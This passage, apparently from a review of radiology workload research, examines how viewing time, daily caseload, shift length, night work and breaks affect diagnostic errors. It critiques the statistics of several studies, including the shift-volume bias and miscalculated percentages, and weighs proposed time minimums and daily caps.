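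Another laboratory study from 2007 suggests a simpler cause. People searching for rare targets got into the habit of answering quickly, and missed many. They missed fewer when they could correct their last answer, because they had often seen the target but pressed the wrong key. An inspector who presses "accept" every few seconds has much less chance to catch such a slip than a radiologist who dictates a sentence and then signs it. A plant may therefore gain more from an undo button than from a longer interval between parts.

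Slips do not explain every miss, though. Li, Hulleman and Wolfe (2024), in *Errors in visual search*, had students look for a letter T among Ls and gave them one second to take back a mistaken keypress. Each of 300 displays appeared twice, in a mixed order. The misses were almost entirely random, so a person who missed a target once was little more likely than usual to miss it the second time. Someone who misses 10% of targets in this way would miss only about 1% twice, so a second look can recover most of them. However, the letters were plain white on grey, and a faint tumour is harder to see on every look. For random lapses, a separate second pass may be a better use of extra time than a slower first one, but this experiment did not compare the two.

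Readers who search longer also raise more false alarms. Christensen and colleagues found that the observations radiology residents made late in a search were more likely to be false alarms than real findings. In *Time course of perception and decision making during mammographic interpretation*, experienced readers detected 71% of the true lesions within 25 seconds, while trainees detected 46% within 40 seconds. Searching longer revealed few new lesions and increased the risk of error.

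In a mammography study covered by Diagnostic Imaging, each extra minute of viewing was associated with a 12% higher chance that a radiologist would correctly call a cancer case abnormal. But among radiologists who were very confident in their assessment, each extra minute was also associated with a 42% higher risk of a false alarm. The radiologists chose how long to look and spent more time on images with significant findings, so part of the extra time was a result of suspicion rather than a cause of detection.

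The same caution applies to late observations in general, because a reader who has searched for a while has already found the easy findings and is left with the doubtful spots. An imposed extra minute will probably add false alarms if the reader spends it on those spots, but it may be more useful if spent on areas not yet searched. Diagnostic Imaging describes an eye-tracking study of lung CT in which 13 readers searched for an average of 3 minutes 16 seconds and found between 47 and 114 of the 157 nodules. Readers who searched more of the lung tended to find more, though the correlation was only moderate. A minimum time per case does not control where the reader looks, which is one reason Patel and colleagues suggest consistent search patterns or checklists to reduce overlooked findings.

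### Stopping after the first finding

Readers may also stop searching a case too soon after a first find. Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues (2026) revived this idea in *Satisfaction of search*, despite the earlier evidence against it. Their participants searched pictures of forests for semi-transparent faces, some easy to see and others faint. Each picture held no faces, one or two, and participants had to average no more than 30 seconds per picture.

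Sixty people without medical training found 58% of the faint faces when these appeared alone, but only 48% when the same picture also held an easy one. When they missed a faint face, they had searched for an average of 16.5 seconds if there was no other face, but only 12.8 seconds if they had found an easy one, not counting the time they spent reporting the easy one.

After finding a face, some people kept searching for only about 2 seconds and others for as long as 21. Those who searched longer found more of the faint faces (a correlation of 0.54), and their detection of faint faces fell less when an easy face was present. The second relationship was weaker, with search time explaining only about a tenth of the variation between people. The experiment did not assign anyone to search longer, so more careful people may have both searched longer and found more.

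Eighteen radiologists took a shorter version of the test at a congress in Vienna. They found 69% of the faint faces that appeared alone and 50% of those that appeared with an easy one, although they spent longer on each picture than the lay participants did. Like the lay participants, they stopped searching sooner after finding a face. The team had calculated that it needed about 40 participants, and the test used faces in a forest rather than tumours in scans, so it gives little idea of how often radiologists miss a faint abnormality alongside an obvious one in a reading room.

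Some evidence from real scans supports this. Hollingworth and colleagues describe an experiment by Kevin Berbaum's group, who added an obvious nodule to chest CT scans that already contained another abnormality. The readers, mostly trainees, spent 9 seconds longer on the slices with the added nodule and 12 seconds less on the rest of the scan. Their total reading time did not change significantly, so earlier experiments that measured only total time may have missed early stopping.

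A minimum time per case also fails to detect radiologists who stop searching too soon after the first finding. A radiologist who spends eight minutes measuring and describing an obvious tumour, then two minutes on everything else, meets a ten-minute minimum. To check for early stopping, an auditor needs to know how much time the radiologist spent on the case after the first finding. The auditor can get this from a viewer log only if the log records scrolling or marks as well as when the case was opened and closed.

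### The shape of the speed-accuracy curve

The experiments suggest that detection rises steeply with viewing time at first, then levels off below 100%. For cancers on a chest film, the rise slows somewhere between one and four seconds. After that, readers find little more with extra time, and false alarms may keep increasing. Decision errors, which extra time may not fix, help explain why detection levels off where it does.

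For abdominal CT, the only two data points come from Sokolovskaya's team. If their result holds, five minutes was on the steep part of the curve for those radiologists. The study can't show whether ten minutes was on the flat part, because nobody in it read more slowly than normal. The usual assumption that current reading times are long enough is therefore untested for abdominal CT.

The curve also moves with the mix of cases. The table below combines the detection rates of Oestmann and colleagues in different proportions.

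| Cancers in the queue | Detected in a quarter of a second | Detected with unlimited time |
|---|---|---|
| All obvious | 70% | 98% |
| 90% obvious, 10% subtle | 66% | 96% |
| 10% obvious, 90% subtle | 34% | 76% |
| All subtle | 30% | 74% |

With all the time they wanted, the same readers, working in the same way, would detect 96% of cancers in one queue and 76% in another. Lengthening the minimum time per case would therefore not raise the 76% to 96%.

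A single minimum would not suit every examination either. The useful range of viewing times for detecting a cancer on a chest film is a few seconds, while a CT scan takes minutes to read. Radiologists also read the same type of examination at different speeds. A 20-second minimum for mammograms would hardly affect the slower of the two Oslo radiologists compared earlier, but it would hold back the faster one on most normal cases. If a department sets the minimum high enough for a complicated cancer patient, a radiologist with a normal scan can meet it by leaving the images open while doing something else.

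A minimum time that only catches rubber-stamped reports may be far below the point where accuracy starts to suffer. To find rushed work, it makes more sense to compare a reader's time with their own usual time for the same type of examination, as in the New Jersey experiment. If a radiologist who normally takes ten minutes to read an abdominal CT starts taking five, their work is worth checking, even if a colleague has always taken six.

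## Cases per day and the daily limit

A department can also cap the number of cases per shift, but this makes each case safer only if the risk of error per case rises with the reviewer's daily caseload. Several research groups have reported more errors on busy shifts, one of them using records of nearly three million examinations. But some of these groups compared whole shifts, and a busier shift is more likely to include an error even if the risk per case stays the same.

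### Why shifts with errors are busier

*Effect of Shift, Schedule, and Volume on Interpretive Accuracy* (Hanna, Lamoureux and colleagues, 2018) analysed a year of work at a teleradiology practice, whose radiologists read hospitals' scans remotely and wrote preliminary reports. Radiologists at the hospitals read the scans again, and they or the practice's own quality checks identified disagreements. A committee confirmed 4,294 major discrepancies in 2,922,377 examinations, or 0.15%. Shifts averaged 67.6 examinations overall and 119.0 when they included a major discrepancy.

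The gap is large, but a busy shift has more cases, and so more chances for error. In this invented example, the risk of error is the same for every case.

| | Quiet shifts | Busy shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Number of shifts | 100 | 100 |
| Cases per shift | 20 | 60 |
| Total cases | 2,000 | 6,000 |
| Errors | 4 | 12 |
| Errors per 1,000 cases | 2 | 2 |

The average shift has 40 cases. Twelve of the 16 errors happen on busy shifts, so the average shift with an error has 50 cases (assuming no shift has two errors). Volume makes no difference here, as the last row shows, but an analyst who compared 50 with 40 might conclude that it causes errors.

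The size of this bias is easy to calculate. If errors are rare and the risk per case is constant, a shift with twice as many cases is twice as likely to contain an error. Weighting each shift by its number of cases, n, gives the expected volume of a shift with an error:

average of n² ÷ average of n = mean + variance ÷ mean

In the example, the mean is 40 and the variance is 400, so the formula gives 40 + 10 = 50.

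For the teleradiology practice, the mean was 67.6 examinations per shift and the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) was 60.2. If volume had no effect on the risk per case, shifts with a discrepancy would therefore average about 121 examinations, almost exactly the 119 that Hanna and colleagues observed. They also found more discrepancies per shift as volume rose, as expected if the risk per case is constant.

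High volume could still have a harmful effect that these results hide, because the longest lists may have contained simpler cases or gone to the best readers. A much better test would compare discrepancies per case read at each level of volume, separately for each type of scan.

The same problem affects shift length. According to Health Imaging's *Long hours, high volumes escalate likelihood of radiologist error*, shifts without a major discrepancy averaged 7.98 hours, and shifts with one averaged 8.97. If radiologists read at a steady pace, longer shifts contain more cases, so the formula predicts an average of about 8.85 hours for shifts with a major discrepancy even if risk stays constant. The abstract by Hanna and colleagues instead gives 8.97 hours as the average time into the shift at which errors occurred. The two descriptions can't both be right, because nearly every error would then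 have to fall at the very end of its shift. The team found more discrepancies late in shifts, peaking between the tenth and twelfth hours, and fatigue is one possible reason.

*Impact of Shift Volume on Neuroradiology Diagnostic Errors* (Ivanovic, Paydar and colleagues, 2023) compared shifts in a similar way at the American academic hospital whose error audit appeared earlier. Shifts with no recorded error averaged 34.1 cases, with a standard deviation of 18.6, and shifts with an error averaged 46.6. If every case carried the same risk of error, shifts with an error would average 34.1 + 18.6² ÷ 34.1, or about 44 cases, so constant risk accounts for roughly 10 of the 12.5 extra cases. This estimate is slightly low because the 34.1 leaves out the shifts with errors, and including them would raise it by about one case.

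One comparison in the same paper largely avoids the problem because both groups of shifts contain errors, but of different kinds. Radiologists averaged 49.5 cases on shifts when they overlooked something and 43.3 on shifts when they misjudged a finding. This fits the earlier evidence that faster work goes with overlooked findings. However, the paper classes 84% of errors as perceptual (overlooked findings), which would make the combined average about 48.5, not 46.6, so the figures warrant some caution.

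Comparing radiologists only with themselves still leaves the bias, because each radiologist has more chances to make an error on a busy day. Allegretto's *Could radiologist work overload cause diagnostic errors?* describes a Dutch study of 49 errors on CT scans, in which Ömer Kasalak's team found that workload on the day of the error was 121% of the radiologist's daily average. If a radiologist's daily workload typically varies by about 46% of its average, a constant risk of error per case would be enough to produce that figure. Fifteen of the 49 errors happened on days with a below-average workload.

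An analyst can avoid the bias by dividing errors by cases, as in the last row of the invented table, because busy shifts then add to both numbers. The analyst can also compare cases with errors to randomly chosen cases without them, instead of comparing shifts. Having more cases then raises a shift's chance of supplying a comparison case as much as its chance of supplying an error.

Ivanovic, Broadhead and colleagues (2023), in *Factors Associated With Neuroradiologic Diagnostic Errors*, took this approach in the matched comparison described earlier. Cases with errors came from shifts averaging 50.0 examinations, and those without errors came from shifts averaging 45.4, close to the 44 expected under constant risk. The gap shrank from 12.5 cases to 4.6, but higher volume was still associated with higher odds of error (odds ratio 1.27) after adjustment for reading time, weekend work and other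 factors.

That is the best evidence from this hospital that volume matters, because it accounts for differences between readers and, in part, between cases. The team found the link only on weekdays, perhaps because the smaller number of weekend cases made an effect harder to detect.

### Errors per thousand cases

The most specific proposal for a daily limit comes from the 2024 paper by Ivanovic and colleagues. They calculated errors per 1,000 examinations at each shift volume and judged 92% of the 643 recorded errors clinically significant. They then searched for the cut-points that best separated safer shifts from riskier ones, first with two groups of shifts, then with three and four.

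| Grouping | Examinations per shift | Recorded errors per 1,000 | Odds ratio against the quietest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two groups | 26 or fewer | 1.59 | – |
| | 27 or more | 2.58 | 1.63 |
| Three groups | 19 or fewer | 1.34 | – |
| | 20–28 | 1.88 | 1.40 (p = 0.10) |
| | 29 or more | 2.60 | 1.94 |
| Four groups | 24 or fewer | 1.59 | – |
| | 25–66 | 2.44 | 1.54 |
| | 67–90 | 3.03 | 1.91 |
| | 91 or more | 2.07 | 1.30 (p = 0.25) |

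The differences were highly significant except where the table gives a p-value. The team attributes the dip above 90 to the small number of shifts in that range. They recommend a limit of 19 to 26 examinations per shift.

Two of the paper's headline percentages are wrong. The error rate at 67 to 90 examinations is 3.03, which is 2.26 times the rate of 1.34 at 19 or fewer. That makes it 126% higher, not 226% as the paper reports. If limiting shifts to 19 examinations lowered the overall error rate from 2.36 to 1.34, errors would fall by 43%. The paper suggests a reduction of 57%, which is actually the share of errors that would remain. Using the published percentages in a business case would overstate the benefit of a cap.

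Even the corrected figures are right only if volume causes the whole difference between busy and quiet shifts. Ivanovic and colleagues tried every possible cut-point, or every fourth or tenth one, and kept those that gave the strongest statistical result. This tends to exaggerate the difference between the groups and make the p-values too small. A department that applied the same limit to new data would probably see a smaller difference.

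The search also sorts shifts into groups, so the rates in the table would rise in steps even if the true rise were gradual. The best single cut-point was 26, but with more groups the lowest cut-point moved to 19 or 24. The difference between shifts of 19 or fewer and shifts of 20 to 28 could also be chance, so the case for a cap of 19 instead of 28 is weak.

Most of the rise occurs at low volumes. The rate increases by 82%, from 1.34 on shifts with 19 or fewer examinations to 2.44 on shifts with 25 to 66, but by only another 24% on shifts with 67 to 90. The quietest shifts may also differ in other ways. The team excluded shifts with 10 or fewer examinations because many were probably administrative days or days off when someone was catching up on leftover work. Some shifts with 11 to 19 examinations may have been similar, and a radiologist clearing a few leftover scans works under different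 conditions from one on a full clinical shift.

The analysis did not adjust for the difficulty of the scans or for shift length, which ranged from six hours on weekday evenings to up to twelve at weekends. A limit of 26 allows 14 minutes per case in a six-hour shift, 21 in a nine-hour shift and 28 in a twelve-hour shift. Ivanovic and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold should vary with shift length.

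They also did not adjust for weekend work. They cite earlier findings that experience, trainee involvement and the emergency setting did not affect errors, but their own case-control study linked weekend reading to 69% higher odds of error. Weekend shifts can be long, so some of the extra errors on busy shifts may be due to weekend work. Weekend work can't explain all of them, because the case-control study found the same link between volume and errors on weekdays alone.

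The hospital may also have noticed errors more often on some shifts than others, depending on how busy they were, because its audit relied partly on corrected reports. If emergency patients return for more scans than outpatients, their doctors will find more of the original errors. If emergency shifts are also busier, the recorded error rate would rise with volume even if the true rate did not. The hospital's random review of past cases avoids this problem, so error rates based only on those cases would be a useful check, though they would include fewer errors.

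The increase is still plausible, because it agrees in direction with the case-control study and fits the first comparison of shifts better than it might seem to. The published rates imply that about 78% of examinations took place on shifts with 27 or more examinations. If the risk on those shifts was about 60% higher than on quieter ones, the average volume of shifts with an error would be only about two cases above the constant-risk prediction. A comparison of averages can therefore exaggerate the effect of volume, but it can also show little change when the risk does rise with volume.

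### The first scan of the day and the fifth

An auditor can track a reader's results through a day's list instead of comparing busy and quiet days. Obaro and colleagues did this with the CT scans of the colon (CT colonography) they had timed at two hospitals. They numbered each reader's colonographies in the order they were read that day, then checked hospital records to see whether endoscopy or surgery had confirmed a polyp or cancer.

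The share of scans that led to a confirmed polyp or cancer fell by 38%, from 12.3% for the first scans of the day to 7.6% for the fifth and later scans. The odds of a confirmed finding fell by 7% with each successive scan, after adjusting for differences between radiologists and hospitals.

The share of scans that the radiologists called abnormal also fell during the day, from 21.7% of first scans to 13.7% of the fifth and later ones. When they reported a polyp and the patient had a follow-up test, they were right about 90% of the time, however many scans they had already read. If they had only become stricter about what to report, they would probably have been right more often later in the day. The steady rate fits better with radiologists overlooking some polyps, though it was already so high that a small rise would be hard to detect.

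Nobody checked the later scans for missed polyps, so the fall in detection indicates more misses only if patients whose scans were read later in the day had as many polyps as the others. Both hospitals normally read scans in date order, which makes it less likely that radiologists moved the most worrying patients to the front. But fifth scans come only from days with at least five scans, while first scans also come from days with only one or two. If patients on the busier days had fewer polyps, detection would fall with position even if the radiologists stayed equally alert. Comparing first and fifth scans only on days with at least five would remove this problem.

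Reading faster does not seem to explain the whole fall in detection. At the quicker hospital, the average time per scan dropped from 19.9 minutes for the first to 16.4 for the fifth and later ones. At the slower hospital, the time for a normal scan stayed the same throughout the day, but the team reported that the fall was consistent across both hospitals. A minimum reading time would therefore probably not prevent all of it.

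Obaro and colleagues also found that radiologists who spent longer on scans they called normal tended to find more polyps. Each 16% increase in time went with a 1% increase in the detection rate, which probably means one percentage point. At the quicker hospital, 16% is just under three extra minutes. But this result compares only seven radiologists, and the slower ones may have been more careful in other ways, so it cannot show that a fast radiologist would find more polyps by taking three more minutes.

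The team proposed a minimum of 20 minutes per scan, a target of 30 minutes for normal scans, and no more than four scans without a break. They chose 20 minutes because it was the average for the first scan of the day at the quicker hospital. The minimum therefore describes existing practice, and nobody had shown that accuracy drops when a scan gets less time.

They suggest reading about eight scans in a four-hour session, in two blocks with a half-hour break between them. At 20 minutes per scan, eight scans and the break take 3 hours 10 minutes. At 30 minutes per scan, they take 4 hours 30 minutes, so a manager would have to reduce the list to seven scans or lengthen the session.

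### Busy hours within a shift

A daily total does not show whether the cases arrived evenly. A resident (a doctor training in radiology) with 40 scans over a night may read three an hour for most of it and ten in the hour after a road accident. In *Evaluating Resident On-Call Performance*, Wildman-Tobriner, Cline and colleagues (2018) measured both total and hourly volume over 518 weekend call shifts at their hospital. They compared residents' preliminary reports on 4,695 CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis, some including the chest, with the final reports and found 145 discrepancies (3.1%) that could have affected the patient's care in the short term.

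For each scan, they also counted how many CTs the resident read from half an hour before it to half an hour after. When the resident read six or more in that hour, an average of at most ten minutes each, the odds of a discrepancy were 1.6 times as high as with five or fewer (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 2.3).

The effect of the whole shift looked larger. Residents' odds of a discrepancy on each scan were 2.97 times as high on shifts with at least 51 CTs as on those with 30 or fewer. Because these odds are per scan, busy shifts did not look worse merely because they had more scans. But the confidence interval runs from 1.19 to 6.46, so the true effect could be slight or very large. Shifts with 30 or fewer CTs must also have been rare, since the average shift already had about 58 in 2011, with a standard deviation of 10.

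According to Radiology Business' *High-volume shifts associated with increased discrepancy rates among radiology residents*, the discrepancy rate nearly doubled between 2013 and 2015. Volume also rose each year, to an average of about 75 CTs per shift in 2015, so the busiest shifts fell mostly in the later years, when the residents and the doctors checking their work may also have been different.

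This problem affects the hourly result less, because each shift can have both busy and quiet hours. But the result doesn't show why busy hours are worse. Residents may read faster when scans pile up, but they may also get more phone calls. The hospital changed its call schedule and added a coordinator to handle calls during peak hours on some shifts. If the calls cause many of the discrepancies, a coordinator could help without reducing anyone's caseload.

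Not all studies find an effect of volume. Dean, Qadi and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of Provisional Reports by Radiology Residents on Call*, reviewed 993 overnight CT and MRI examinations at a hospital trust in Nottingham over three weeks in 2022. Consultants disagreed in some way with 144 of the residents' reports (14.5%). The busiest hour, from 11 p.m. to midnight, had the most discrepancies (20 in 135 scans), but its rate of 14.8% was almost the same as the overall rate.

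Here, too, error counts alone would be misleading. The discrepancy rate was 14.7% in the three busiest hours combined and 14.4% in the rest of the night. Discrepancies that might have changed treatment made up 4.4% of scans in the busiest hour and 5.6% overall. Dean and colleagues found no significant difference between hours. But some hours had fewer than 25 scans in the whole study, and the figures combine all the nights, so a quiet 11 p.m. and a busy one count as the same hour. The study cannot rule out an effect as large as the one Wildman-Tobriner and colleagues found.

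*Correlation among on call resident study volume, discrepancy rate, and turnaround time* similarly shows no significant correlation between volume and discrepancy rate in a large review of residents' preliminary reports. The paper recommends that hospitals check their own figures before adding help for residents on call, because residents learn from working independently. That is a fair objection to a uniform cap on trainees' cases, though it matters less in a department where the trainees' error rate rises with volume.

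Brown, Burck and Neep (2024), in *Workload as a predictor of radiographer preliminary image evaluation accuracy*, compared 1,152 comments by radiographers at an Australian hospital with the radiologists' reports. The radiographers take X-rays and write comments to flag urgent findings before a radiologist reads the images. The researchers found no significant link between the average number of X-ray examinations per hour and accuracy, but noticed that accuracy was always below 85% at times of day with more than seven examinations an hour.

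Neither result is much use for setting a limit. The count of examinations covered the whole department, which had one radiographer at night, two during the day and three in the evening, so a busier hour did not necessarily mean more work per person. Each hour of the day had only 48 comments. If true accuracy were 85% throughout, chance alone would put most hourly figures between 75% and 95%, and the observed figures ranged from 79% to 94%. The researchers also counted a missing comment against accuracy, so a busy radiographer who skipped one lowered the score without misreading anything.

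### What a daily cap would cost

Murphy reported in Health Imaging that after the first comparison of shifts, Ivanovic's department was considering a maximum of 40 examinations per day once fully staffed. The later analysis led to the proposed limit of 19 to 26. A department whose radiologists read 40 per shift would need about 54% more shifts to do the same work under a limit of 26.

Reading 1,000 examinations takes 29 shifts at 34 examinations per shift, about the average in this hospital, and 53 shifts at 19 per shift. If volume caused the whole difference in the published error rates, the lower volume would reduce recorded errors in those 1,000 examinations from 2.36 to 1.34. By this rough estimate, the hospital would staff 23 extra shifts for each recorded error it avoided.

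The cap would require far fewer extra shifts per error prevented if it also prevented errors that the hospital's audit missed. The audit found roughly one in 13 to one in 21 errors, by the estimate given earlier. If unrecorded errors rise with volume as recorded ones do, each extra shift would prevent more than half an error. Nobody knows whether they do, so a department considering such a cap should first improve its audit, for example with random second readings on both busy and quiet shifts.

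Sharing the work more evenly costs less than adding shifts. Ivanovic and colleagues describe, as a first step, workflow changes that reduce extreme volumes without making people work more often. Whether this prevents errors depends on how risk rises with volume. Suppose one radiologist reads 20 cases and another reads 60, and the department gives them 40 each. If the risk per case climbs steadily with volume, total expected errors fall. If the risk instead jumps from 1.59 to 2.58 errors per 1,000 cases above 26 cases, the total rises by about 11%, because both radiologists are now above the threshold. Moving cases away from a radiologist with 80 is therefore easier to justify than giving everyone the same number.

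A cap also needs a rule for what counts as a case. Ivanovic and colleagues counted each accession number (the identifier for a separately ordered examination) as one case, so an MRI of the brain and an MRI of its blood vessels in the same patient counted as two. At a hospital that orders both under one number, a radiologist would do more work before reaching the limit of 26. Copying the limit without the counting rule could therefore allow a substantially heavier day than the researchers intended.

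## Hours on shift, fatigue and breaks

Even with a cap on cases per shift, a reviewer may work for hours without a break or through the night. People use "fatigue" for the effects of minutes since the last break, hours into the shift, and time of day, and these effects usually build up together. A radiologist finishing a 12-hour night shift at 8 a.m. has worked through the hours when people normally sleep and may not have had a break since 5 a.m. The cause of any extra misses matters because the remedies differ. Breaks interrupt a long run of cases and shorter shifts reduce the hours worked, but neither moves night work to the daytime.

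### Before and after a day's reading

Krupinski, Berbaum and colleagues (2010), in *Long Radiology Workdays Reduce Detection and Accommodation Accuracy*, tested 20 radiologists and 20 residents on 60 bone examinations, half of them with fractures. The readers took the test before a day of clinical reading and again after one. Their accuracy, measured as the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, fell from 0.885 to 0.852. This area is the chance that a reader rates a randomly chosen case with a fracture as more suspicious than one without, so readers put about 15 of every 100 such pairs in the wrong order after work, compared with 11 or 12 before.

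This measure does not depend on the reader's decision threshold, so the fall means that readers had become worse at telling fractures from normal bone, not just more reluctant to report them. *Human Factors and Human-Computer Considerations in Teleradiology and Telepathology* describes an eye-tracking study of some of the same images. Late in the day, readers looked at the images for longer and their eyes took longer to reach the fracture, so they had not been rushing.

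The same group then tested 22 radiologists and 22 residents on chest CT in *Do Long Radiology Workdays Affect Nodule Detection in Dynamic CT Interpretation?* (2012). According to Taylor-Phillips and Stinton, the residents' accuracy fell from 79% to 75% after a day's work, but the radiologists' did not fall. In a third study, 20 radiologists who looked for major fractures on CT after eight hours of work did as well as 20 rested readers from the earlier studies (0.945 and 0.944).

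An ordinary working day therefore seems to reduce accuracy slightly, mainly among trainees and perhaps mainly on subtle findings. The experiments cannot separate the effect of hours worked from that of time of day, because the late test always came after work. They also provide little evidence about very long days. Krupinski's team, quoted in HealthLeaders Media, noted that the average workday in the fracture study was about eight hours and that many radiologists work longer.

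### Night shifts and their last hours

Ruutiainen and colleagues compared ten residents' preliminary reports on 8,062 examinations with the final reports. Taylor-Phillips and Stinton give the rate of major discrepancies in this study as 2% in the last two hours of a shift and 1% earlier. Pesapane, Gnocchi and colleagues (2024), in *Errors in Radiology*, describe the shifts as 12-hour nights and put 29% of the errors in the last two hours. The two accounts agree if residents read at a steady pace, since a doubled rate in the last sixth of the shift would then produce two sevenths of the errors, or 29%.

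That is a large effect, but the last two hours of a night shift also fall in the early morning, so it may partly reflect the time of day rather than the hours worked. The teleradiology records discussed earlier also had more discrepancies late in shifts, but they do not isolate the cause either. Sistrom and colleagues found a similar decline without a long night. In their simulation of critical-care reading, residents' performance fell through an eight-hour shift, with a statistically significant drop by the sixth hour.

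Fully trained radiologists also make more errors at night. *CT interpretation errors more common after hours* (Yee, 2020) reports that Anika Patel's team at Mayo Clinic Arizona studied body CT scans read by 32 fellows, doctors who had completed residency and were training further in a specialty. Most fellows made more errors at night than by day, and their error rate was highest in the second half of the night. Their caseloads were lighter at night, so volume is an unlikely explanation. Patel's team suggested that working against the body clock might contribute.

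Ten of the 32 fellows made fewer errors at night, but chance could produce much the same result, so this alone is not a good reason to give those ten the night shifts. If a fellow's true error rate were 2% by day and 3% at night, an audit of 100 day scans and 200 night scans would still show a lower error rate at night about a quarter of the time.

The largest drop in accuracy comes from a small experiment described by Taylor-Phillips and Stinton, in which 12 radiologists and residents read bone X-rays once during the day and once in the morning after an overnight shift. The area under the curve was 0.926 during the day and 0.806 after the night shift, a fall more than three times as large as the one after a day's work. By the morning reading, they had worked a full shift and missed a night's sleep, so the result is evidence against continuing to read after a night shift, but it doesn't measure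 accuracy during one.

#### Hospitals without a night effect

*Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists* found no increase in errors at night at a Shanghai hospital. Senior radiologists corrected 21.9% of the juniors' night reports and 25.1% of their day reports. The paper's summary calls the night rate significantly lower, but its own test found no significant difference (p = 0.24). Ten of the 14 juniors had a lower correction rate at night. The rate also fell within shifts, from 28.9% to 22.2% by day and from 22.9% to 19.0% at night.

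However, the workload fell after 2 a.m. The juniors read about 30 reports an hour before then and 10 an hour afterward, so the time per report rose from two minutes to nearly six. The hospital also required at least 24 hours of rest before a night shift. These conditions may have offset the effects of working late. The reviewers may also have become tired. They checked reports during their own shifts, and a reviewer who checks less carefully at 6 a.m. makes fewer corrections even if the juniors make as many mistakes.

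The Nottingham audit by Dean and colleagues avoids that problem because consultants checked the night's reports the next morning. They disagreed with 14.8% of the residents' reports from before 2 a.m. and 14.1% of those from later in the night, so there was no general decline in accuracy. But the audit is too small to test for a rise in discrepancies like the one Ruutiainen's team found. After 7 a.m., six of 73 scans had a discrepancy that might have changed treatment, which falls between the four or so expected at the rate for the rest of the night and the eight or so expected at double that rate.

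*Discrepancies between Radiology Specialists and Residents in Fracture Detection from Musculoskeletal Radiographs* (Huhtanen et al., 2023) found no significant overall rise in errors on evening or night shifts, but according to its published *Correction*, residents made more errors at night than in the morning or evening. The correction also attributes the 18% of missed diagnoses that occurred between 3 and 5 p.m. to fatigue. That figure means little unless we know what share of the X-rays radiologists read in those two hours.

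The evidence supports extra caution about the last hours of a long night shift, especially for trainees. It is not enough to set a standard figure for how much worse night reading is, because workload, rest and how a hospital finds errors can all change the result.

#### Time of day in breast screening

Breast screening studies have larger numbers and cover mostly daytime work, but their results on time of day conflict. Taylor-Phillips and Stinton describe English data in which readers were about 7% more likely to recall a woman for further tests between 5 p.m. and 1 a.m. than at other times, with no significant difference in cancer detection. In a tomosynthesis study reported by Imaging Technology News (2022), less experienced radiologists recalled more women later in the day. In a Norwegian study, by contrast, sensitivity and false alarms both fell through the day. These results are too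 inconsistent for a department to use in choosing its reading hours.

### Time since the last break

The idea that people miss more as a session goes on comes from the Second World War, when radar operators began to miss aircraft and submarines after 30 to 45 minutes. Norman Mackworth then had Royal Air Force observers watch a clock hand for two hours and report when it jumped two steps instead of one. They missed more of the double jumps after half an hour, and he recommended half-hour watches. Psychologists call this decline in detection the vigilance decrement and have reproduced it many times in laboratories.

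Unlike a jump of the clock hand, which is over in a moment, a mammogram stays on the screen until the reader decides. In *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016) therefore tested whether the decrement affects real screening. Their English trial of reading order, mentioned earlier, included 1,194,147 women and 360 readers, with a median batch of 35 cases. If readers become less alert during a batch, having one of the two readers work through it in reverse order should give every mammogram at least one fairly fresh reader.

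Reversing the order made no detectable difference. The pairs found cancer in 0.88% of women when they read in opposite orders and in 0.87% when they read in the same order. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.2 fewer to 0.4 more cancers found per 1,000 women with opposite orders. Recalls and disagreements between readers did not differ significantly either.

This result is weaker evidence against a vigilance decrement than it seems. Suppose each reader misses 10% of cancers in the first half of a batch and 20% in the second, independently of the other reader. If they read in the same order, both miss 1% of cancers in the first half and 4% in the second, or 2.5% on average. If they read in opposite orders, both miss 2% throughout. Reversing the order therefore catches an extra 0.5% of cancers, or about 0.05 per 1,000 women. Even if all the misses fell on the hardest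 quarter of cancers, it would catch fewer than 0.2 more per 1,000, well within the trial's margin of error. A reader's misses could therefore double during a batch without a detectable effect on the trial's main comparison.

#### Two hundred mammograms without a break

The readers' individual decisions are more informative. Many readers worked through several batches in a row, so Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, numbered cases in order from the reader's last break of at least 20 minutes. They analysed only the first reader's decisions, for 1,069,566 women from the trial. Their measure of sensitivity included the 8,761 cancers found at screening and another 2,046 found in the next three years.

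In the study, cancer detection and sensitivity did not change significantly over runs of up to 200 cases, which take about two hours at the median of 36 seconds per case. The share of women the reader wanted to recall fell from 4.66% at the start to 3.99% by the 40th case, 3.69% by the 100th and 3.24% by the 200th. Mean reading time fell from 73.7 to 55.1 seconds, and readers raised fewer false alarms.

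The drop in recalls appeared even when readers went through batches in reverse, so differences between women screened early and late are unlikely to explain it. It also appeared when the team compared sessions of similar length, so it did not result from quick readers with low recall rates choosing longer sessions.

The result for cancer detection is less certain. The odds of detecting a cancer changed by a factor of 0.998 for every five further cases (confidence interval 0.994 to 1.0008). Over 200 cases, the odds would fall by about 8% (range 21% lower to 3% higher). The data rule out a collapse in detection, but they are compatible with a fall large enough to matter in a screening programme.

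#### The Norwegian result

Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021), in *Does it matter for the radiologists’ performance whether they read short or long batches*, did find a significant fall. They analysed 2.9 million readings by 148 radiologists and counted a pause of at least 15 minutes as a break.

| | England | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Recalls or false alarms | Recalls fell from 4.66% to 3.24% | False alarms fell from 5.4% to 3.9% |
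| Reading time per case | Mean fell from 73.7 to 55.1 seconds | Median fell from 35 to 23 seconds |
| Cancers detected by the reader | About 8% lower odds, not significant | Fell from 4.0 to 3.6 per 1,000 readings |

The English figures cover the start of a session to the 200th case. The Norwegian figures cover the 10th case to the 200th, or to the 150th for reading time. The two studies reach different conclusions, but their estimates of the fall in detection are similar, at 10% in Norway and about 8% in England. Only the Norwegian fall is statistically significant.

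Some of the Norwegian fall in detected cancers may not be due to the readers. Backmann and colleagues estimated that sensitivity dropped from 88.6% to 84.8%, which would reduce detected cancers by only about 4% if cancers were spread evenly through each batch. Later cases probably included fewer cancers, because readers could change the order of cases and radiographers or first readers sometimes pointed out suspicious mammograms. Readers found 7.2 cancers per 1,000 among the first three cases of a batch, nearly twice the later rate. The team excluded those three cases from its main analysis, but reordering may also have affected later positions.

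The sensitivity figures include only cancers that at least one of the two radiologists flagged, so cancers that both overlooked do not count as misses.

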